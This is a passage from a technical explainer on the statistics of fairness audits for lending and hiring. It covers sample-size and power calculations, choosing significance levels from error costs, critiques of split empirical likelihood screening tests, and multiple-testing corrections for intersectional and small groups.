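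Suppose the auditor has 2,000 applicants per group, a tolerance of 5 points and an α of 5%, then changes one setting at a time. These are the chances that the test flags lenders with true disparities of 4 and 8 points:

| | 4-point disparity flagged | 8-point disparity flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 1.1% | 61% |
| α raised to 10% | 2.7% | 74% |
| Sample raised to 4,000 per group | 0.5% | 86% |
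| ε lowered to 3 points | 16% | 94% |

Raising α reduces missed violations but increases false alarms, while more data reduces both. Lowering ε also changes which lenders count as unfair, so it may not be the best option even though it appears to be. Under the lower ε, a disparity of 4 points is a violation, so the 16% in the last row are correct alarms and the test misses the other 84%.

An auditor who thinks 5 points is acceptable might still test against 3 points to be safe. With 2,000 applicants per group, this has the same effect as keeping the 5-point tolerance and raising α to about 36%. With 20,000 per group, the test would flag a lender at exactly 5 points more than 99% of the time. If the auditor raises α instead, the false alarm rate at 5 points stays at the level they set, whatever the sample size.

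When the sample is fixed, α also determines the power against any given disparity. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) makes this point about a regulator who tests whether a developer has trained a model on a sensitive attribute. The null hypothesis is that the developer has done so, so a false positive clears a model that breaks the rule. A regulator who makes false positives rarer will also clear fewer compliant models.

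### How many people a test needs

Let δ be the true disparity, n the number of applicants in each group and β the accepted probability of missing a violation of size δ. The standard error of the gap is

SE = √((s_A² + s_B²)/n)

Let z_α be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, and z_β the value it exceeds with probability β. The cut-off for the observed gap has to meet two conditions:

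1. To limit false alarms to α for a lender exactly at the tolerance, the cut-off must be ε + z_α × SE.
2. To detect a disparity of δ with probability 1 − β, the cut-off can be no higher than δ − z_β × SE, because the observed gap exceeds that value with probability 1 − β.

The smallest sufficient sample makes the two values equal, so that δ − ε = (z_α + z_β) × SE. Solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (s_A² + s_B²)/(δ − ε)²

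With a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, z_α is 1.645, z_β is 0.842 and the square of their sum is about 6.18. At approval rates of 60% and 54%, s_A² + s_B² is 0.4884. The number of applicants needed in each group is then

- to detect that a 6-point disparity is above zero: 6.18 × 0.4884/0.06² ≈ 840
- to detect that it is above a 5-point tolerance: 6.18 × 0.4884/0.01² ≈ 30,200

The lender's disparity is 6 points above zero but only 1 point above the tolerance. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of that distance, so testing against the tolerance takes 6², or 36, times as many people as testing against zero. Detecting an excess of half a point over the tolerance would take about 121,000 applicants per group, and detecting a tenth of a point would take about 3 million.

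A better test statistic wouldn't help much, because when the observed gap is normally distributed with a known standard error, no test based on it detects more violations than a simple cut-off with the same α. Judging a lender close to the tolerance therefore always takes a large sample, whether the auditor is trying to prove a violation or the lender is trying to prove compliance. But a lender with a gap of 5.1 points does barely more harm than one with a gap of 4.9, so it makes sense to decide in advance on the smallest excess worth detecting, plan the sample size to detect it, and accept that the test will miss many smaller violations.

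*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same formula. It uses 1.96 instead of 1.645, although its hypothesis is one-sided, and this raises the two figures to about 1,065 and 38,300. An auditor who follows the tutorial will get a power of about 88% instead of 80%.

The best way to divide a sample between the groups is in proportion to s_A and s_B, which for the lender is almost exactly half and half. If group B makes up 10% of applicants, detecting the 6-point disparity takes about 4,700 people in total when the auditor samples applicants at random, compared with 1,680 when the auditor deliberately samples equal numbers from each group.

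Criteria that apply to only part of a group need larger samples. For equal opportunity, the auditor has to divide each group's variance in the formula by the share of its applicants who would repay. If 70% of applicants in group A and 63% in group B would repay, and the lender approves 77% and 71% of them respectively, the audit needs about 1,000 applicants per group instead of 840. In Singh and colleagues' example, a model that predicts incomes from US census survey data, auditing the true positive rate took about 1.6 times as many people as auditing statistical parity.

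The same limits apply to audits of a model's internal workings. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) analyses probes, simple classifiers that look for a bias signal in a language model's internal representations. It measures their success by the AUC, which is 0.5 when there is no signal. By its formula, a test on 200 examples at 5% significance has 80% power only if the true AUC is at least about 0.60. With 2,000 examples, about 0.53 is enough. After a negative result, an auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the signal or has one too weak for an audit of that size to detect reliably.

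All these figures depend on the test using the data efficiently. *FairTree* (2026), which presents a method for finding subgroups on which a model performs badly, simulated two tests on 500 records. One kept high power even when the minority was 20% of the sample, while the other, a permutation test, had low power at every minority share.

### Certifying a violation and screening for one

How many false alarms an auditor should accept depends on what happens after an alarm. Tang and colleagues distinguish certification, which supports a formal declaration that a system violates the tolerance, from screening, which gives early warning. A false certification may lead to a fine, whereas a false warning leads to a closer look. They stress that nobody should treat a screening alert as a certified violation.

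US bank supervisors have worked in two such stages. *Fair Lending Oversight of National Banks*, a 2022 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the practice at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Each year, OCC economists search mortgage data for statistically significant differences between groups, for example in denial rates. Examiners then compare the files of rejected and approved applicants and ask the bank for an explanation. GAO notes that disparities in the mortgage data do not by themselves prove discrimination.

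GAO reviewed six examinations of loan approvals from 2018 to 2020. In all six, the examiners found individual credit reasons for the denials, such as recent bankruptcies or low credit scores. The differences in denial rates that the screen picked up may still have been real, rather than sampling noise, and the credit histories may have caused them. Six hand-picked cases can't show how often that happens. In each of four examinations of loan prices, the examiners at least considered citing a violation.

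The regulator had also tightened part of its screen. Until 2017, it flagged a bank for possible redlining (giving worse access to credit in some neighbourhoods because of who lives there) if the disparity was significant in a single year. From 2018, the disparity had to persist and the bank had to compare badly with similar lenders. A stricter rule produces fewer false alarms, which follow-up examinations can reveal, but a regulator learns about missed violations only if it also examines some banks that passed the screen. GAO found that the regulator hadn't assessed how doing fewer examinations affected its ability to detect deficient practices at smaller banks.

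### How the screening tests work

For certification, Tang and colleagues use constrained empirical likelihood, which in large samples matches the one-sided test above. For screening, they propose two new tests, split empirical likelihood (SEL) and adjusted split empirical likelihood (ASEL).

Both tests divide a group's records into two halves and pair each record in one half with a record in the other. If M is the outcome for a person and θ is the target that the group's average should match, each pair gives two numbers:

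difference = M_a − M_b

sum = M_a + M_b − 2θ

The differences average out to zero whatever the disparity is, because both people come from the same group. The sums average twice the disparity. The test then combines three components:

- The baseline, T₁, measures how far the average difference is from zero.
- The gate opens only if the average sum is significantly above 2ε, at a level that Tang and colleagues set to 8%.
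- The second component, T₂, measures how far the average sum is from 2ε in SEL, and how far it is from zero in ASEL.

The test statistic is T₁ when the gate is closed and T₁ + T₂ when it is open. The auditor raises an alert if the statistic exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% cut-off for a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom.

ASEL is the stronger test because a disparity near the tolerance is much further from zero than from ε. In a large sample, T₂ is then so big that an open gate practically guarantees an alert. For a system exactly at the tolerance, the gate opens 8% of the time. In the other 92% of cases, the baseline alone exceeds the cut-off 5% of the time. The false alarm rate is therefore

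0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.126

or 12.6%, compared with 5% for the certification test. For SEL it is about 8.9%, because an open gate doesn't always lead to an alert. Tang and colleagues state openly that their screening tests exceed 5% at the tolerance and present this as the price of greater sensitivity.

### Does the extra machinery pay?

An auditor who can accept 12.6% false alarms has a simpler option, which is to run the certification test with α set to 12.6%. Tang and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their large-sample formulas allow it. Let x be the amount by which the disparity exceeds the tolerance, in standard errors, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The chances of an alert are

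certification test: Φ(x − z_α)

ASEL: 1 − 0.95 × Φ(1.405 − x)

SEL has a longer formula. These are the results for all the tests:

| | Well within tolerance | At the tolerance | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification test at 5% | 0% | 5% | 26% | 64% | 91% |
| SEL | 5% | 8.9% | 26% | 61% | 89% |
| Certification test at 8.9% | 0% | 8.9% | 36% | 74% | 95% |
| ASEL | 5% | 12.6% | 38% | 74% | 95% |
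| Certification test at 12.6% | 0% | 12.6% | 44% | 80% | 97% |

For a lender with 5,000 applicants per group and a 5-point tolerance, x = 1 corresponds to a disparity of about 6 points. ASEL detects that disparity 38% of the time, clearly more often than the 5% certification test. But the certification test detects it 44% of the time if α is raised to 12.6%, with the same false alarm rate as ASEL at the tolerance and fewer false alarms below it. SEL does worse still, raising more false alarms than the 5% certification test while detecting no more violations at x = 1 and slightly fewer at x = 2 and x = 3.

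The baseline component causes this because the differences within pairs average zero whatever the disparity, so T₁ contains no information about unfairness. ASEL is in effect an ordinary one-sided test at the 8% level, followed by random flagging of 5% of the systems that pass it. Even a system with no disparity will be flagged 5% of the time, however much data there is. The pairing is also arbitrary, so two auditors with the same records could pair them differently and reach different verdicts.

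The screening tests can be less sensitive than certification. In Tang and colleagues' analysis of COMPAS, at a stated confidence level of 90%, the lower bound on the gap in predictive parity was 2.51 points for the certification test, compared with 2.35 for the ASEL screening test and 2.09 for the SEL screening test. With a tolerance of 2.4 points, the certification test would have declared a violation, but neither screening test would have raised an alert. The screening tests were probably less sensitive because the gate stayed at 8%, which is stricter than the 10% used for certification.

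This may not hold in small samples, where the bell curve may be a poor approximation. In simulations with 30 and 100 skewed observations, ASEL had the highest power of the five tests that Tang and colleagues compared. But they didn't equalise the tests' false alarm rates, so the result doesn't show that ASEL uses the data better. A fair comparison would adjust the cut-offs until every test had the same false alarm rate at the tolerance. ASEL might still have the highest power on some kinds of data, but in their simulation of 26 groups with about 38 records each, it falsely flagged groups far more often than the certification test did. Until someone runs the adjusted comparison, raising α is the better way to build a sensitive screen.

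### Choosing α from the costs of errors

The usual 5% is a convention, and ASEL's 12.6% is a by-product of its settings. A better choice of α starts from how common violations are and how much each error costs. Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, give the basic accounting. If a share π of the systems are unfair, then out of all the systems tested

share with a true alarm = π × power

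share with a false alarm = (1 − π) × α

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 lenders, with samples large enough for a power of 80% at an α of 5%. To be cautious, assume that every acceptable lender is exactly at the tolerance, where false alarms are most common. The results would be:

| Unfair lenders | α | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
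| 20 (2%) | 1% | 11 | 10 | 53% | 9 |
| 20 (2%) | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 4 |
| 20 (2%) | 20% | 19 | 196 | 9% | 1 |
| 100 (10%) | 1% | 56 | 9 | 86% | 44 |
| 100 (10%) | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 20 |
| 100 (10%) | 20% | 95 | 180 | 35% | 5 |
| 400 (40%) | 1% | 225 | 6 | 97% | 175 |
| 400 (40%) | 5% | 320 | 30 | 91% | 80 |
| 400 (40%) | 20% | 380 | 120 | 76% | 20 |

At the usual 5% significance level, three out of four alarms are false if 2% of lenders are unfair, but only about one in twelve is false if 40% of lenders are unfair.

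To choose among the rows, the regulator has to weigh the errors. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, propose choosing the α with the lowest expected cost for the smallest effect that matters. If a false alarm costs C_F and a missed violation costs C_M, the expected cost per lender is

(1 − π) × α × C_F + π × β × C_M

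A classical result, which *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) applies to a regulator facing many firms, gives the best rule. The regulator should raise an alarm when the data are more than K times as likely under a violation as under the null hypothesis, where

K = (1 − π) × C_F/(π × C_M)

For a bell curve this becomes a cut-off for z:

cut-off = d/2 + ln(K)/d

Here d is the distance between the unfair and the acceptable lenders in standard errors, which is 2.49 in the example. If 10% of lenders are unfair and missing one is five times as costly as a false alarm, K is 1.8 and the cut-off is 1.48, so the best α is about 7%. For other shares and costs, it would be:

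| Unfair lenders | Both errors cost the same | A missed violation costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 7% |
| 40% | 8% | 22% |

The best α also falls as the sample grows. With four times as many applicants, it would drop from 7% to about 0.5%, because the regulator could then reduce false alarms sharply and still catch nearly all the violations.

Miller and Ulrich found a similar pattern when they modelled scientific studies run at significance levels of 0.5% and 5%. The stricter level was better when fewer than about 10% of the tested effects were real, and the looser one when more than about 40% were. Between those shares, the choice depended heavily on how much harm false positives did. The gain from a better significance level can be modest, though. In a worked example from *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, a guide to software for these calculations,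 raising the level from 5% to 10% reduced total errors in 2,000 studies from 250 to 222.

The harm from each kind of error depends on the stage of the audit. At the screening stage, a false alarm takes some of an examiner's time, while a missed violation does more harm the more people it affects. This favours a high α for screening and a low one for certification. A regulator could screen lenders at α = 20% and retest the flagged ones at 5% on fresh samples of the same size. Only 1% of lenders at the tolerance would fail both tests, and the regulator would still catch 76% of the violations, compared with 56% for a single test at 1%. However, it would need a second sample from every flagged lender.

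The hardest input to find is π. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare hint from real decisions. It studied 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group, by the standards of US employment law. These are shares of applications rather than positions, so a few large employers could account for many of them. Still, they suggest that a regulator of hiring tools shouldn't assume violations are very rare.

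Without such evidence, Mudge and colleagues would treat the two hypotheses as equally likely. With equal costs, that gives an α of about 11% in the lender example. But it assumes that half of all lenders are unfair, which few regulators could defend. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* lists domain knowledge and replication rates in similar studies as possible sources for the estimate. A regulator could also do the calculation for several values of π and publish all the results.

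Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, avoid needing π by minimising the worst-case expected loss relative to a decision-maker who knows the truth. They also allow the decision-maker to postpone the decision and pay for another study, so the best significance level depends on that study's cost and precision. From an estimate and its standard error, they calculate the most worth paying for more evidence. This amount is higher when the evidence is inconclusive and lower when the estimate is already precise, because a mistake would then involve only a small effect.

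They applied the method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up study as precise as the original. The median price worth paying for the follow-up was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000 because more evidence was very valuable for a few programmes. An auditor could do the same calculation with the gap minus the tolerance, after putting a monetary value on each percentage point of disparity. For a lender with 30,000 applicants per group and an observed gap of 5 points, the remaining uncertainty is less than one point either way, and another large sample might cost more than the extra precision is worth.

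## Testing many groups and small groups

The tests so far compared one pair of groups. Audits usually cover many, because a system can treat the sexes alike and the races alike and still disadvantage one combination of the two. Suppose a lender approves 70% of group A women and 70% of group B men, but only 50% of group A men and 50% of group B women. If the four combinations are the same size, men, women, group A and group B all have an approval rate of 60%, so only an audit of the combinations would find the 20-point gaps.

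The number of groups grows quickly when auditors combine characteristics. Himmelreich and colleagues get 2,592 groups from six characteristics, without counting age. Every extra group gives the auditor another chance of a false alarm and usually leaves fewer people in each group.

Suppose a system treats 26 groups fairly and the auditor tests each one independently with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%, so the audit will flag at least one fair group about 74% of the time. With 2,592 fair groups, the auditor should expect about 130 false alarms.

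### Two ways to correct for the number of groups

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 26 groups and an overall level of 5%, the auditor flags a group only if its p-value is at most 0.05/26, or about 0.0019. The chance of at least one false flag can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tests, which is 5%. Himmelreich and colleagues recommend the correction when group memberships are independent, but this bound also holds when groups overlap, in which case the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

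The cut-off for a one-sided z test rises from 1.645 to 2.89, which reduces power. Detecting the same violation with 80% power then takes about 2.25 times as many people in every group.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. To apply it to m groups at a target of 5%, the auditor:

1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. gives the p-value in position k a limit of k × 0.05/m;
3. finds the last position at which the p-value is within its limit;
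4. flags the group in that position and every group before it.

Here is the procedure for ten groups:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.020 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.035 | no | no |
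| 8 | 0.35 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | no | no |

The auditor flags five groups. These include the fourth, which misses its limit but is flagged because a later group meets its limit. The auditor would flag six groups without correction, and only two with Bonferroni, which sets the limit at 0.005 for every group.

The limits come from an estimate of the share of flags that are false. If all ten groups were fair, a cut-off of 0.025 would flag 0.25 of them on average. The auditor has flagged five, so the estimated share is 0.25 out of five, or 5%. The procedure uses the loosest cut-off that keeps this share within the target.

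It therefore limits the false flagging rate, which is the expected share of wrongly flagged groups among all the groups an audit flags. (An audit that flags nobody counts as zero.) This limit applies to the average over many audits. An auditor who flags 20 groups at a target of 5% should expect at most about one mistake, but a particular audit may contain four, and the auditor cannot tell from the result which flags are wrong. If every group is fair, any flag makes the share of false flags 100%, so the false flagging rate equals the chance of at least one false flag, and the procedure keeps that chance to 5%, as Bonferroni does.

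A regulator who plans to fine a lender over its treatment of one group should therefore prefer Bonferroni or another method that limits the chance of even one false flag. A few false flags are acceptable when the aim is only to list groups for closer investigation.

A firm that has to prove that every group is within the tolerance needs no correction for multiple testing. If one group is really beyond the tolerance, the firm can pass only through an error in that group's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But the more groups there are, the more likely a fair firm is to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing for each of 26 independent groups, it has only a 6% chance of passing the whole audit.

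### A simulated audit of 26 groups

Tang and colleagues ran 100 simulated audits with the Benjamini-Hochberg target set to 5%. In each audit they spread 1,000 records at random over 26 separate groups, about 38 records per group. The outcomes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance was 0.25, which for approval rates near 57% would be about 12 percentage points. These are the results for their certification test, which supports formal findings of a violation, and for ASEL, the more sensitive of their two screening tests:

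| Simulated system | Measure | Certification test | ASEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disparity in any group | Audits with a false flag | 0% | 30% |
| Every group exactly at the tolerance | Audits with a false flag | 5% | 90% |
| Half the groups at the tolerance, half 0.25 beyond it | Violations found | 19% | 58% |
| Half the groups at the tolerance, half 0.25 beyond it | False flagging rate | 4% | 16% |

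The certification test met its target, with five false alarms in 100 audits. That many audits can't establish the rate very precisely, so the result is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%.

ASEL's 90% follows from its design. For a group exactly at the tolerance, it has an 8% chance of switching on an extra component that nearly always produces a flag. With 26 such groups, the component switches on at least once in 89% of audits (1 − 0.92²⁶). The correction can't prevent this because it assumes that small p-values are as rare in fair groups as they should be, and ASEL's scores don't meet that condition. Tang and colleagues say that they entered the scores as an experiment and don't claim to control the false flagging rate.

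The 30% in the first row has a different cause, since the extra component rarely switches on when there is no disparity. ASEL works with pairs of records, and each group has only about 19 pairs, but its p-values come from a large-sample approximation. Corrections for many groups depend on very small p-values, where such approximations are usually least accurate, so one that is good enough for a single test at 5% may be poor for 26 tests at 0.2%.

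The correction that made the certification test more reliable also made it much less likely to detect violations. For a single group of 38 records with a disparity 0.25 beyond the tolerance, an uncorrected test would detect the violation about 46% of the time, while the corrected test detected it 19% of the time.

ASEL found three times as many violations, but an auditor could find as many with an ordinary one-sided test and a looser cut-off. In this simulation, flagging every group with a p-value below about 0.09 would also find 58% of the violations, with a false flagging rate of about 13% instead of ASEL's 16%.

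The certification test detects more violations than the t-test when the data are skewed. In a version of the simulation with strongly skewed outcomes, where half the groups were 0.10 beyond the tolerance, the certification test detected 47% of the violations and the t-test detected 13%. Both kept the false flagging rate below 5%.

### Bounds for overlapping groups

Tang and colleagues proved that their certification test works with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure only for groups that don't overlap. But a woman under 25 belongs to three groups (women, people under 25, and women under 25), so an unlucky sample of young women affects the test results for all three.

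Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a bootstrap method that takes account of the overlap. It gives a lower bound on the gap between each group's rate and a target, such as the average for the whole population, and with the chosen confidence all the bounds hold at once. In simplified form, the auditor:

1. draws a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement;
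2. calculates how far each group's gap in the new sample exceeds its gap in the real data, and multiplies the excess by the square root of the group's share of the records;
3. notes the largest of these scaled errors over all the groups;
4. repeats this several hundred times and takes the value t that the largest error stays below in 95% of the samples.

The bound for each group is then

lower bound = observed gap − t/√(group's share of the records)

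If the largest scaled error is below t, all the others are too, so all the bounds hold together. Groups that share many members tend to have similar errors, which makes the largest error smaller than it would be among the same number of unrelated groups, but the Bonferroni correction does not account for this.

Because the bounds cover every group, the auditor can report whichever group seems worst after seeing the results, and its bound will still be valid. There can even be infinitely many groups, as long as they have a reasonably simple form, such as all ranges of income. In one example with 4,000 records, Cherian and Candès simultaneously bounded the accuracy of a set of predictions over 1,275 overlapping ranges of an input variable.

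The second step needs scaling because rates in tiny groups vary so much that they would otherwise always produce the largest error, and every group would get the same very loose bound. For groups below a minimum share, which Cherian and Candès set to 1%, the method can't estimate the scaling reliably and gives them much looser bounds. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 records and t is 0.015. The allowance for error is then about 5 percentage points for a group of 1,000 people and 15 points for a group of 100. For a group of 50 it jumps to 60 points, which makes the bound practically useless.

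In small samples, the bounds also hold less often than their stated confidence, and the shortfall is larger than Cherian and Candès suggest when they call it minimal. In one of their simulations, bounds with a stated confidence of 90% all held at once in only 81% of trials with 200 records and 88% of trials with 1,600.

For flagging, they consider false alarms less serious than false assurances of fairness, so they use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They prove that it works for overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no and the auditor knows the target in advance. With yes-or-no outcomes, the errors of two overlapping groups are never negatively correlated, and the procedure remains valid under that kind of dependence. They have no proof for estimated targets, but in 1,000 simulated audits per setting, the false flagging rate stayed well below the stated 10%.

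They applied this to scores from COMPAS, the reoffending score, for 6,781 defendants grouped by race, sex and age. (The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another.) They looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share rated high-risk among people who did not reoffend, was more than 5 points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants the high rates were concentrated in the young. An audit by race alone would not have shown how much of the disparity concerned age.

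They also looked for groups in which a high-risk rating came true unusually rarely, and flagged women, women under 25, and White women under 25. Tang and colleagues found their largest shortfall among White women under 25 without correcting for the number of groups, so it is reassuring that the finding holds after a correction. But the three groups are nested, and all three flags may come from the youngest White women. The flags still count as three separate successes in the false flagging rate, so an auditor who tests many overlapping versions of one real problem can raise a false flag elsewhere and still keep the rate within its limit.

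### Allowing violations in a few groups

When there are thousands or millions of groups, even an efficient correction can't help if most groups have no members in the data. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) proved in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* that this limit applies to any test for the largest gap. If a system might mistreat just one of many equally common groups, the auditor doesn't know which one to look for, so a random sample must include enough people from every group. The sample size needed is at least proportional to the number of groups divided by ε².

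They make the problem easier by testing the average gap among the worst-treated groups that together make up a chosen share s of the population, instead of the largest gap. They adapted this measure, the conditional value-at-risk, from finance. Suppose there are 100 equally sized groups and s is 25%. If one group is 20 points from the overall average and the other 99 are practically at it, the worst 25 groups have an average gap of 20/25, or 0.8 points. If ten groups are 20 points away, the average gap is 8 points. With a limit of 5 points, the auditor would accept the first system and object to the second.

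The test never estimates the rate of any single group. It uses pairs of people from the same group. If all groups have the same approval rate, two people from one group are no more likely to get the same decision than two people picked from the whole population. If the rates differ, they are more likely to. The chance that both members of a pair are approved is the square of their group's approval rate, so the pairs allow the auditor to estimate

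V = average of (group's approval rate)² − (average approval rate)²

which is the variance of approval rates across groups. If the worst share s of groups has an average gap of ε, V is at least s × ε². The auditor declares a violation when the estimate reaches half that value.

The pairs are also why the method needs so much less data. Among 10,000 people drawn at random from a million equally sized groups, about 50 pairs will share a group. Among 20,000, about 200 pairs will. Doubling the sample quadruples the pairs, so the sample only has to grow with the square root of the number of groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that no test based on random sampling of equally common groups can improve on this rate.

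For example, with a million groups, a 20-point gap and a share of 25%, a rough calculation suggests that the auditor needs about 4,000 pairs for the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, if the test uses the pairs efficiently, which requires about 90,000 people. The paper's formula implies that even the best possible test for the largest gap in any group would need more than 4 million people.

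An auditor who can choose whom to sample does even better by picking groups at random and sampling two people from each. Every person then belongs to a pair, so 4,000 pairs require only 8,000 people, however many groups there are. This works only if the auditor can find two members of any group it picks.

Besides deliberately allowing some violations, the test doesn't identify the badly treated groups. It also distinguishes only between no gap and a gap of at least ε, with no guarantee for anything in between. In the same example, suppose half the groups are 10 points above average and half are 10 points below. The worst quarter then has an average gap of 10 points, well under the limit of 20, but V is 0.01, twice the cut-off of 0.005, so with a large enough sample the test would almost always find a violation.

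Monteiro Paes and colleagues also use a very weak standard to calculate how many groups a fixed budget can cover. They call an audit reliable if its error rate is below 45%, when guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. An auditor making a real decision would need a lower error rate, and so could cover far fewer groups.

### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

Ferrara and colleagues still test each group individually, but they change the calculation when the group is small. Their method compares a group's approval rate with the rate among everyone else. The auditor first counts the approvals and refusals inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses the same large-sample z test as for the lender.

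If any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian calculation. It starts from a prior, a distribution that represents what the auditor assumes before seeing the data. The default prior is flat, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal to each group's counts. The auditor combines the prior with the counts, draws thousands of plausible pairs of approval rates from the result and calculates the gap for each pair. The middle 95% of these gaps form a credible interval, and the auditor declares a violation if zero lies outside it.

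The experiments on COMPAS and US census data (the Adult dataset) covered groups defined by race, age and sex and all their combinations. In one small group of defendants, the observed gap exceeded the ten-point threshold, but the interval was too wide to rule out a gap of zero. In the group of defendants for which the threshold's result had depended on how the data were split, the new test gave the same result every time.

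Such consistency is weak evidence that a test is good, because a test with very little power will also return the same result nearly every time. The new test's result also changed with the split for one census group near the borderline.

The method also tests each group separately at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of groups. The categories in the COMPAS data allow up to 83 groups and combinations, so an auditor who flagged every significant result could expect around four false flags from a fair system.

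Ferrara and colleagues describe the Bayesian intervals as calibrated for any sample size, but the flat prior can give misleading results when approvals are rare. If a lender approves 5% of applicants, a single approval in a group of four is enough for the test to conclude that the lender favours that group. Yet about 19% of such groups would have at least one approval by chance, even without favouritism. The prior's imaginary approval and refusal pull the estimated rate towards 50%, which is harmless when a lender approves 57% of applicants but misleading when it approves 5%.

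### How small is too small

Some groups are too small for the test to show a violation against them even if the system refuses every member. If a lender refuses a share r of all applicants and all n members of a group, the flat prior leaves a probability of rⁿ⁺¹ that the group's true refusal rate is below r. To declare a violation, the auditor needs this probability to be at most 2.5%. With r at 90%, that takes 35 members, the figure that Ferrara and colleagues report. These are the smallest groups for other refusal rates, with and without a Bonferroni correction for 26 groups:

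| Share of all applicants refused | One group tested | 26 groups tested |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 70% | 10 | 19 |
| 90% | 35 | 65 |
| 95% | 71 | 135 |
| 99% | 367 | 691 |

Total exclusion is the easiest discrimination to prove, and less extreme cases require larger groups. The minimum group size is highest where most people are refused, as in hiring for popular jobs, because a few more refusals are hard to detect. The last column also shows that adding groups to an intersectional audit so that nobody is overlooked makes it harder to prove a violation against any of them.

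Himmelreich and colleagues object to fairness measures that protect small groups less. Their principle, which they call minimal justice, is that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others. They mainly criticize a proposal by Michael Kearns and colleagues to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population before comparing it with a limit. If the limit is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a gap of 100 percentage points would satisfy the rule. Disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, so a group may lose protection because the records are poor rather than because the group is small.

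A significance test applies the same standard to everyone, so it doesn't break this principle in the same way. But it can have the same effect on a group of 20 applicants. If the lender refuses 90% of all applicants, even refusing all 20 would not lead to a finding in the group's favour. Making the firm prove fairness instead, as in the pessimist's model, would remove the firm's protection, but then no firm could pass the test for such a group.

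One way to make estimates for small groups more stable is to pool data. An auditor can merge groups, for example by combining age bands, or use a statistical model that pulls each small group's estimate towards what its race, sex and age would separately predict. But when groups are merged, a gap in favour of one can cancel out a gap against another, and the model assumes that combinations of characteristics add little to their separate effects. If the harm comes from the combination itself, as in the example of women in group B, the model will shrink the effect that the audit was meant to find.

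A more informative prior can also lower the limit. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using historical results. If an earlier audit found that the lender had refused all 20 of a group's applicants, and the auditor counts those refusals in full, the auditor needs only 15 further refusals instead of 35. If the lender says it has since replaced the system, the verdict depends on whether the old evidence still applies. A prior that assumes most systems are fair would raise the limit.

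The best solution is to get more data, where possible. An auditor can sample more people from small groups or combine several years of records. An auditor who can run the system can also submit the same applications with different group entries, so the number of real applicants no longer limits the test. This method finds only the effects of the entries the auditor changes. If none of these options works and there are, for example, only twenty refusals, which is too few for a test, the auditor can still read the files and compare each refusal with similar applications that the lender approved.

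### Choosing what to report

The corrections work only if the auditor counts every test. An auditor who looks through 26 groups and reports the ordinary p-value for the largest gap has still run 26 tests. Each metric adds more tests, so checking 26 groups for statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity takes 78. If those tests were independent, a system that met all three criteria would still have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm.

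A firm can use the same freedom to hide a violation. Ferrara and colleagues warn that auditors can choose the metric that best suits their goals, and ask auditors to report every metric they tested. The lender in the opening example could publish its equal approval rates among people who would repay and leave out the 6-point gap in overall approval rates.

Either side can also manipulate the correction by adding groups. Suppose a firm adds 90 groups that nobody suspected of being mistreated to the ten in the table above, and all 90 have p-values above 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits become ten times stricter, and the five groups that were flagged before no longer are. An accuser could instead add groups with obvious violations, which would loosen the limits for the doubtful ones.

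The usual protection is for the auditor to fix the analysis in writing before seeing the outcomes. The written plan covers the criterion, the groups and their definitions, the comparison group, the tolerance, the test and the correction. Details such as the boundaries between age bands matter, because moving a boundary by a year or two may change a verdict.

A fixed plan can't include groups that nobody thought of. To find such groups, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the records in half. The auditor searches one half freely, for instance with a decision tree that divides people into groups with different error rates, and then tests those groups on the other half. Only the tests on the second half count towards the correction for multiple testing.

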